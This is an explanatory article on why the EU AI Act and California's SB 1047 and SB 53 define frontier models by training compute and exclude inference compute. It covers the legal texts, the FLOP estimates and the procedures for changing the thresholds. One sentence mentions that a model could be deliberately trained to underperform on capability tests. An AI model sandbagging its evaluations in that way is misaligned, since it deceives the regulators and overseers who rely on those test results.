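# Why the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047 and SB 53 count only training compute

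## What exactly do the EU and California definitions count?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 put extra safety duties on companies that make the most powerful AI models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have done so too, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. All three identify those models mainly by the amount of computation used to make them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU act and 10^26 in both California measures. Computation that a model uses after its release to answer questions or do work for people does not count toward either threshold.

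### Training, inference and the unit of measurement

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic step of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The laws count a running total of FLOP, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the theoretical top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 300 years to reach the EU threshold, so developers use thousands of them at once.

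A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which software combines with a piece of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). One such prediction is a forward pass, and it costs roughly two operations per parameter. To train the model, the developer's software compares the prediction with the token that really came next, then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Learning from a single token therefore takes about six operations per parameter, and the usual estimate for a whole training run follows directly:

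training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is all the computation used to make the model. Most of it has usually gone into the first large run, known as pre-training. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to make good attempts more likely.

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Running the model takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token. Inference scaling means getting better results by using more compute at this stage, without changing the model's parameters. For example, a model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, produce a hundred answers from which a program picks the best, or search through a tree of possible continuations.

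### The three legal texts

The AI Act has a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the first paragraph of Article 51, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it on other grounds. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the second paragraph uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest the classification.

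The EU AI Act's preamble, whose recitals guide the reading of its articles, explains what "used for its training" includes. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total covers whatever a developer does to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The words "prior to deployment" exclude compute used for long chains of reasoning after release, even though such reasoning may enhance what a model can do.

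SB 1047 also used a training compute threshold, but added a cost threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or decimals, at a cost above $100 million. The developer was to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. The bill also defined a "computing cluster", using speed rather than total operations, as linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

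SB 1047 still applied to a copy of a covered model, as a "covered model derivative", after someone combined it with other software or connected it to tools. But the original model had to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Adding software to a smaller model could not bring it into scope, however much computation the software used at run time.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the following year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), described it as a step back from direct mandates toward transparency and reporting. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test and the separate fine-tuning limit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) whose training took more than 10^26 operations.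 That total includes the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

That change matters for models near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company spends 9×10^25 operations on the original run and another 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, the two plainly count together, and the total of 1.1×10^26 puts the model over the threshold. SB 1047 did not say to add them, and its fine-tuning clause applied only to models that were already covered. Later training has also become a larger share of total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on examples added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

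SB 53 also has a dollar threshold, but it applies to the company. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers have the heavier duties.

A provider whose model crosses the EU threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

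### What the Commission treats as training

Neither California text gives much more detail on what belongs in the total. The European Commission does, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer would be unwise to count differently.

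As a general rule, providers should count all compute "that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular anything that directly contributes to changing the parameters. On its own this wording could almost stretch to inference scaling. It doesn't get that far, because the Commission offers it as a reading of cumulative training compute and quotes the recital's "prior to deployment" just before it. The annex then sorts particular activities, and the results look like this:

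| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule; the annex does not name it |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No |
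| Training a separate reward model, or a "teacher" model for distillation | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates so that a developer can train on it. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10. The Commission does not count the compute used for an experiment that fails outright, because the experiment only taught human researchers something and none of its computation fed into the final model.

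Some of the exclusions have odd consequences. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other internet data. Read literally, the exemption also covers a developer who generates data and then publishes it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". The student's total excludes the teacher's training, so a small model can learn a lot from a very large one and remain far below the threshold. Generating the teacher's outputs for the student would presumably still count, because they are private synthetic data. The annex has no example for the harder case of a company that trains its next model on answers its current model gave to customers.

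The Commission lets providers estimate compute by counting chips and hours or by using the formula above, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider could honestly estimate 9×10^24 operations, below the 10^25 threshold, when the true figure is almost 1.2×10^25. Every operation counts equally, whether it uses 32-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones.

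### The same search, before and after release

Generating synthetic data is technically inference, because the model runs without updating its parameters. The EU count still includes it, so the law does not separate training from inference where engineers would. Whether the EU counts compute depends on when and why the model runs.

Counting only the operations that adjust the neural network would miss more than 99% of the computation in training AlphaGo Zero, the program with which DeepMind mastered the board game Go in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran its network many times to explore how the game might continue, and the refined choice of move that came out of this search became a training example. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11, so the program used about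 540 operations to run the network for every one it used to adjust it.

Erben and colleagues would include all of it. They propose counting a doubtful technique if its computation either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that particular model's current state. The self-play meets the second criterion, since those board positions were useful mainly to the version of AlphaGo Zero that produced them.

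This two-question rule is an outside proposal, and the JRC published it with a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position. The two do part ways in places. The experts would leave out the cost of generating synthetic data that other models could reuse, whereas the Commission counts it if the data is private. On self-play they lead to the same answer, because the search plainly contributed to the program's capabilities. (AlphaGo Zero itself would escape the AI Act for a simpler reason: a program that only plays Go is not a general-purpose model.)

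When the finished program plays a human, it searches ahead with the same network and method as it did in training. This search doesn't count under the Commission's guidelines or the experts' rule, because nothing the program computes during the match is used to update its parameters.

Reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way. The model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Under the EU's general rule, the compute used to write the attempts counts toward the total. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, so it is most naturally read as including that compute too, though the statute does not break the process into its parts. If a customer has the model write just as many attempts at the same problem once it is on the market, neither total changes.

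### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, came to 4.06×10^25. Both figures are well above the EU threshold and well below California's, and a 30% error in either direction would not change that. The method based on chips and hours can also give a rough training time. Meta used 16,384 H100s. If they ran continuously at 40% of their top speed, in the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, training would take a little over two months.

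After release, the model uses about 2 × 405 billion operations, or 8.1×10^11 FLOP, to generate each token. At that rate, it will have used as much computation in deployment as in training once it has generated about 47 trillion tokens for its users. (For a model of this type, the break-even point is always about three times the number of training tokens, because training takes six operations per parameter per token and answering takes two.) The legal count is still 3.8×10^25 FLOP. If Meta had instead used the model before release to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, the EU total would have risen by about 8×10^23 FLOP, even though the model performs the same operations when it answers a customer.

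The compute used for a single answer varies just as widely. A 500-token reply takes about 4×10^14 FLOP. An answer that uses a million tokens, such as a hundred attempts of ten thousand tokens each, takes about 8×10^17 FLOP, two thousand times as much. A single unbroken chain of a million tokens would take even more, because the simple formula ignores the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. Even so, it would take about 47 million of these million-token answers to match the training run, and the model's legal compute count is the same whether a customer requests 500 tokens or a million.

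## Why did lawmakers choose training compute and leave inference out?

European and Californian officials explained in some detail why they chose training compute, but they gave no reason for leaving inference out when explaining the definitions. The arguments against counting inference come mostly from researchers and lawyers outside government. Officials most likely left it out because they settled on both thresholds in late 2023, when AI companies improved their models mainly by training them with more compute.

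### Where the numbers came from

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold in any government's rules. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, the order required companies to report to the federal government above an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The 10^26 threshold was about five times the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and no known model exceeded it. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed the 10^26 figure.

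EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, with a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the American order's. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models" at any given time. It covered models that already existed, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas the American order was aimed at the next generation.

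Nobody seems to have derived either threshold from a measurement of danger. Sara Hooker complained in 2024 that neither had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues answer Hooker's criticisms one by one but do not defend the existing figures. They propose choosing a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's to 10^26.

Senator Wiener, who introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, gave the fullest explanation of the threshold by any lawmaker. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, quotes it. Wiener argued that a model's average performance is "predictably related" to its training compute, and that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 FLOP. Safety tests on those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener concluded that testing models before release became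 prudent beyond 10^26 FLOP. The committee added that the bill used the same threshold as the executive order.

At that stage the bill also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. This second criterion was meant to keep up with more efficient training. It might have covered some smaller models that score well because they reason at length, but it still tied expected performance to training compute, and it did not specify how much compute a model could use during the benchmark tests.

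A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition offered "little to no certainty" and that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The coalition also argued that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The committee thought the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. By June 2024 the bill had dropped the performance clause and had a cost test of $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

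The Assembly committee worried that 10^26 might be the wrong number. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, or 10^26 models might prove harmless and overwhelm the regulator with paperwork. The committee also noticed that a little compute used after the original training could matter a great deal. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The committee applied this reasoning only to fine-tuning, not to inference.

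Researchers already knew that run-time compute could substitute for training compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Villalobos and Atkinson on the subject, and game-playing programs had relied on search for years. But no leading AI company had yet built a flagship language model around the idea.

### Do the reasons for training compute hold up?

Wiener's main argument rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its errors. Researchers usually measure error as loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and each tenfold increase cuts its avoidable part by roughly the same proportion. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs reach clearly lower loss.

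But lawmakers care about abilities, which are harder to predict. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute weakly predicts a model's average score across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict its score on any one of them. Wiener was careful to make the same distinction in his statement. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, can therefore infer from compute only that a large model is more likely to have it.

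The relationship also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. If that pace has held since the executive order, a 10^26 run today performs about as well as a 1.6×10^27 run would have then. Some dangerous models are also small. When researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to identify powerful general-purpose models, but a poor measure of danger.

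A stronger argument is that a developer can work out training compute in advance. Recital 112 of the AI Act states that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute, so providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins, and that the run then takes two to six months. This timing suited the laws' duties. SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol before training began, and the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. By contrast, a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Even then, a poor score does not prove that the model lacks an ability, and a developer could deliberately train it to underperform.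 The argument for training compute would weaken if companies began training models continuously, because a developer would no longer commit to a total at a single moment.

Commentators also say that outsiders can check a developer's training compute figure. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and tens of thousands of linked chips running for months are easy to recognize as a large training run. A regulator can also compare an estimate based on chips with one based on the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report.

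This is harder in practice than in principle. Honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two. A developer could split its training among several cloud companies, or belong to the same company as its cloud provider, which makes the provider a less independent source. About three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help. Still, most of the alternatives are harder to check. For example, two competent teams can test the same model's abilities and reach different conclusions.

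The last argument is that training runs using more compute cost more, so a high threshold spares startups and universities. The Commission puts the cost of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million. Most small developers couldn't afford either sum. But computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $41 million in three years. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would therefore gradually cover smaller companies.

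SB 1047's cost test would have prevented that, but if a training run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, the law would not have covered the resulting model, even if such models had proved dangerous. The Assembly committee foresaw this and noted that only the Legislature could fix it.

### Why inference is harder to count

When a company releases a model, customers have not yet used it, and nobody knows how much they will. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a widely used model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. That total mostly measures popularity, so a mediocre chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would cross an inference threshold long before a far more capable model that a few laboratories used for difficult research.

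A better measure would be the compute a model uses on one task. The article considers measuring this on a fixed set of prompts and counting it alongside training compute, but concludes that this may be impractical. Developers rarely publish the data, and researchers know less about how ability relates to inference compute than to training compute. Inference compute can also change without a matching change in ability. Reading a long document takes more compute but doesn't make a model more capable, while quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, can cut the compute with little or no loss of performance.

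Inference is also hard to track. If a customer asks the same question a hundred times and keeps the best answer, the developer may have no way to tell that the requests belong to one task. If the developer has published the model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and the developer never sees the requests. Inference is also easy to spread across small data centers in different places, so a regulator looking for large clusters of linked chips could miss it.

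Erben and colleagues give a different reason for leaving inference out. They write that inference techniques "would be adopted downstream", meaning by the businesses and people who use a model after its developer supplies it, so they place these techniques outside thresholds aimed at developers. They add that combining training and inference compute could still be useful in some contexts.

The study's description suits Llama but fits ChatGPT badly. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and decides how much reasoning its models do before they answer and how much each customer may use. The study's summary names OpenAI's o1 as a system that blurs the line between training and deployment. The AI Act also isn't limited to developers that hand their models over to someone else. According to the European Commission, a provider that builds a model into its own product has generally placed it on the market too.

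The practical objections to a running total of everyone's use are strong, but they apply less to a limit per task. A developer that runs its own model can know before release the most compute it will let the model spend on one request. That figure would not cover users who combine many requests, or models that anyone can download. The developer could still report it on release day, but none of the three definitions uses it.

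### SB 53, written after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, after the California Legislature had passed SB 1047 and before Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI had trained the model for inference scaling, meaning that its results improved when it reasoned for longer. Lawmakers could not have taken the model into account when they wrote SB 1047.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a bill aimed at "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring where and how people use an AI system. A small model that uses a lot of compute at run time would be a good example of his point about size, but the long passages of the veto message that legislators later reprinted do not mention inference compute.

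After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on next steps. In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI warned the group in comments on its draft report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), that training compute thresholds might become obsolete, partly because of "the growing impact of inference scaling." The group's final report also discusses inference scaling and points to the strong benchmark results of o1, its successor o3 and DeepSeek's R1, according to an online summary, *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

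In that final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. They were lukewarm about training compute, suggesting that if lawmakers used it at all, it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserved a closer look. Among measures related to cost, it "may still be the most attractive option", since data size and spending are hard to compare between companies. But they urged policymakers to watch how developers divide compute between development and deployment, and to keep the ability to change the measure as well as the number. They also warned against thresholds based on a developer's own characteristics, such as its number of employees. Inside Global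 Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that they thought such thresholds could miss important companies.

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, so the bill is the best test of whether lawmakers deliberately excluded inference. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes Wiener's case for the bill. He said it applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and that the state's attorney general could adjust the definition as technology changed. The committee itself explained that AI progress "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning putting more resources into training. But its examples of frontier models included o3 and R1, both known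 for reasoning at length before they answer.

Neither Wiener's statement nor the committee's account of the definition mentions inference. When the committee explained why the threshold might need to change, it said that more efficient training could reduce the compute needed to make a dangerous model. It didn't consider that a model might become more dangerous by using more compute after release. (The committee also described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about a hundred billion H100 chips.)

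It came closest when it quoted the experts' advice to watch how companies divide compute between development and deployment. The committee responded to the experts' doubts about compute by announcing an amendment that added a revenue test of $100 million. The test could keep small companies out of the law, but it could not bring in a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. It also based coverage partly on a characteristic of the developer, which is close to what the experts had warned against.

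The July bill contained something like an official standard for choosing a measure. It required the attorney general to consider, in any future definition, whether developers could tell before training or deployment that the law would cover them, whether the test was simple and whether outsiders could verify it. A running total of inference would do badly on all three criteria. But the committee did not use them to explain why the current definition left inference out.

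The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis of the bill prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists the main amendments since July. The amendments raised the revenue test to $500 million and replaced the attorney general's power to change the definition with an annual report to the Legislature. None of the listed amendments concerns inference.

SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models to reason, so its drafters had at least partly caught up with how companies now build these models. There is no record of why they left out inference. They may have thought it too hard to measure, or simply kept a familiar number that experts had called the most attractive of an imperfect set. The second explanation fits the documents better, since 10^26 passed from the executive order to SB 1047 and then to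 SB 53 without anyone publicly reconsidering whether it should include inference.

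## Who can change the thresholds, and have they done so?

The European Commission can change the EU threshold on its own, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Only California's Legislature can change the SB 53 threshold, though a state department must advise it every year. Neither threshold seems to have changed by early December 2026. Governments and experts have pressed the Commission mostly to raise its threshold, which would still be based only on training compute.

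| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Government Operations Agency, with a new board's approval | The Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| What they can change | The thresholds, plus benchmarks and indicators | The number of operations for training and for fine-tuning | Anything in the definitions |
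| When | "When necessary" | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Advice by 1 January 2027, then yearly; no deadline for a new law |
| Could they add inference? | Probably, but a court might disagree | No | Yes, by passing a law |

### How the EU procedure works

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no date, and the Commission decides when an update is necessary. It makes the update through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of an EU law without a new round of legislation.

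The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Article 97, as restated in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives them three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. They can reject the act but not edit it. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they will not object. A new threshold that reached them at the end of December 2026 could apply by the end of March 2027, or by the end of June if one of them took the extra time.

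The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the first term ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

Companies can't negotiate a new threshold through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the European Commission lists threshold updates among the subjects the code should not address.

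### Could the Commission add a threshold for inference?

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to "amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". Its examples of developments that might call for this are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

On a narrow reading, the Commission can change only the number. Paragraph 2 bases its presumption on computation used for training, so a delegated act that replaced training with inference would change what the law measures. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and the measure that determines which companies have the heavier duties is arguably essential. Both of the article's examples are also ordinary reasons to adjust a number.

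But the words "such as" come before those examples, so the list is open. The stated aim is to reflect the state of the art, and leading models now get part of their performance from long reasoning at run time. The European Commission seems to favor a wider reading. It wrote in its Q&A on general-purpose models that the value could be adjusted "and/or additional thresholds introduced". It did not say what an additional threshold might measure, and the Court of Justice could disagree with the wider reading.

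Using benchmarks and indicators would be legally safer, because Article 51(3) names them. The Commission could, for example, specify a test score that a model reaches with a stated amount of inference compute, and keep the presumption at 10^25. But a developer could then no longer work out its legal position from a single number before training ends.

The Commission could probably use a delegated act to add an inference measure next to the existing threshold. Replacing training compute that way would be much harder to defend, and would more likely need an amendment to the AI Act.

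### Designation: a way in for models below the threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still enter the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act set up. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account:

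- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
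- the number of registered end-users

The annex's only item about computation concerns training, but inference can still influence the result. A model's benchmark scores often depend on how long it reasons, and the annex doesn't require the Commission to test it with a small inference budget. The user numbers also roughly indicate a model's total inference.

The European Commission comes closer to addressing inference compute when it writes that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, check its own work or try again after a failure. It is one of the main ways to turn extra inference compute into better results.

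The Commission could designate a small reasoning model without changing any threshold if the model matched much larger ones by reasoning for longer. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of leading models, thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below 10^25 because they are small. The Commission could also use a delegated act under Article 52(4) to update the criteria in Annex XIII and name inference compute there.

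Designation is slower than a threshold, however, because the Commission has to justify designating each model. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, allows another request six months after a refusal.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model so far, as no designation has been confirmed. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list seems to have appeared.

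### California went from a regulator to an adviser

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the number of operations that made a model a covered model and the separate number for fine-tuning. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in place until it acted.

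Under SB 1047, the agency was to consider how much compute had gone into training models likely to cause critical harm, along with similar federal thresholds and the views of outsiders. It could have moved the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 or 10^27, but it could not have counted inference, because the definition would still have covered only models "trained using" the amount of computing power it chose. Lowering the threshold might not have achieved much, since the $100 million cost test would still have applied.

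Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend much broader changes but can't make them. Each year it must assess whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model is supposed to cover models at the frontier of AI development. The department doesn't have to base its recommended definition on training operations alone, so it could recommend that the state count inference too. The Legislature would then have to pass a bill and the governor sign it. Unless lawmakers treated it as urgent, a law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028.

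SB 53 requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. This favors training compute for now, since the best-known foreign threshold, the EU's, leaves out inference compute. The department must also take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. This at least gives critics a regular opportunity to raise inference scaling, as the Institute for Law & AI did before SB 53 passed.

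The remaining criteria are the three from the July 2025 bill: early knowledge, simplicity and outside verification. A limit on compute per task does better on these than a running total, at least when the developer runs the model itself:

- **Early knowledge.** The developer can set the limit before deployment. It may not know the figure before training, but the statute mentions both moments.
- **Simplicity.** The limit is easy to define for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is much harder for an agent that works for days and starts other agents, because nobody has settled where one task ends and the next begins.
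- **Verification.** Customers can often see how many tokens they have paid for. To convert tokens into FLOP, they would also need to know the size of the model, which companies often keep secret. A regulator would probably have to inspect the developer's own records.

An inference measure could therefore meet the first criterion and part of the second, but would be hard to reconcile with the last. That doesn't rule it out, because the department only has to consider these factors. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it did not seem to have published a draft by early December 2026.

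### The push for a higher EU threshold

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the rules for model providers began to apply that August. It also asked the Commission to update the criteria and indicators for systemic risk. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported the request in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, for the regulatory news service MLex. In the same document, France called for a pause in new legislation. A delegated act is consistent with that because it avoids reopening the whole law.

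By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold. Both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital law.

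Erben and colleagues also gave technical support for a higher threshold. The Joint Research Centre (2025) announced their study in October as one of six reports by outside experts, who had worked closely with the Commission's AI Office. They recommended a threshold of 10^26, to be reviewed twice a year. Regulators who want to capture only the most advanced models have to keep raising the threshold as algorithms improve.

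Erben and colleagues warned that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened, partly because of run-time (inference) compute, and wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. But they still considered training compute the best measure available before deployment, so they recommended changing the threshold while continuing to base it on training compute.

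The EU then amended the AI Act but left this part unchanged. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the final text is dated 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, identifies the final text as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The new regulation postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It amends no article between 50 and 56, so the systemic-risk rules in Articles 51 and 52 stay the same, as does Annex XIII. The Parliament and Council did restate the Commission's delegated powers in Article 97, and kept Article 51(3) among them.

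LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that MLex had seen. According to the note, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, and the items it set aside included work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether this meant the Commission would do nothing about the criteria in 2026. If it did, the Commission was postponing the work that could most easily have brought inference into the classification.

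Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July and seems not to have changed since.

### What a higher number would do

Epoch AI's most recent list runs only to about mid-2025. It contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others that the group believed were below that threshold but might have exceeded it. Only two estimates were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Both totals are almost certainly higher now.

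Neither threshold would have picked out the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind, at least at that time. A threshold of about 3×10^25 would have come closer. On Epoch's figures, 11 models were above it and another eight had no numerical estimate, so it would have covered between 11 and 19. This count is rough because Epoch inferred many of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch did not use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute. Inference scaling therefore also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate the training compute that the laws count.

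Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from 23 models on the list. These include two from the French company Mistral AI, Mistral Large (1.1×10^25 FLOP) and Mistral Large 2 (2.1×10^25 FLOP). A higher threshold would be an effective way for a government to get lighter rules for local firms.

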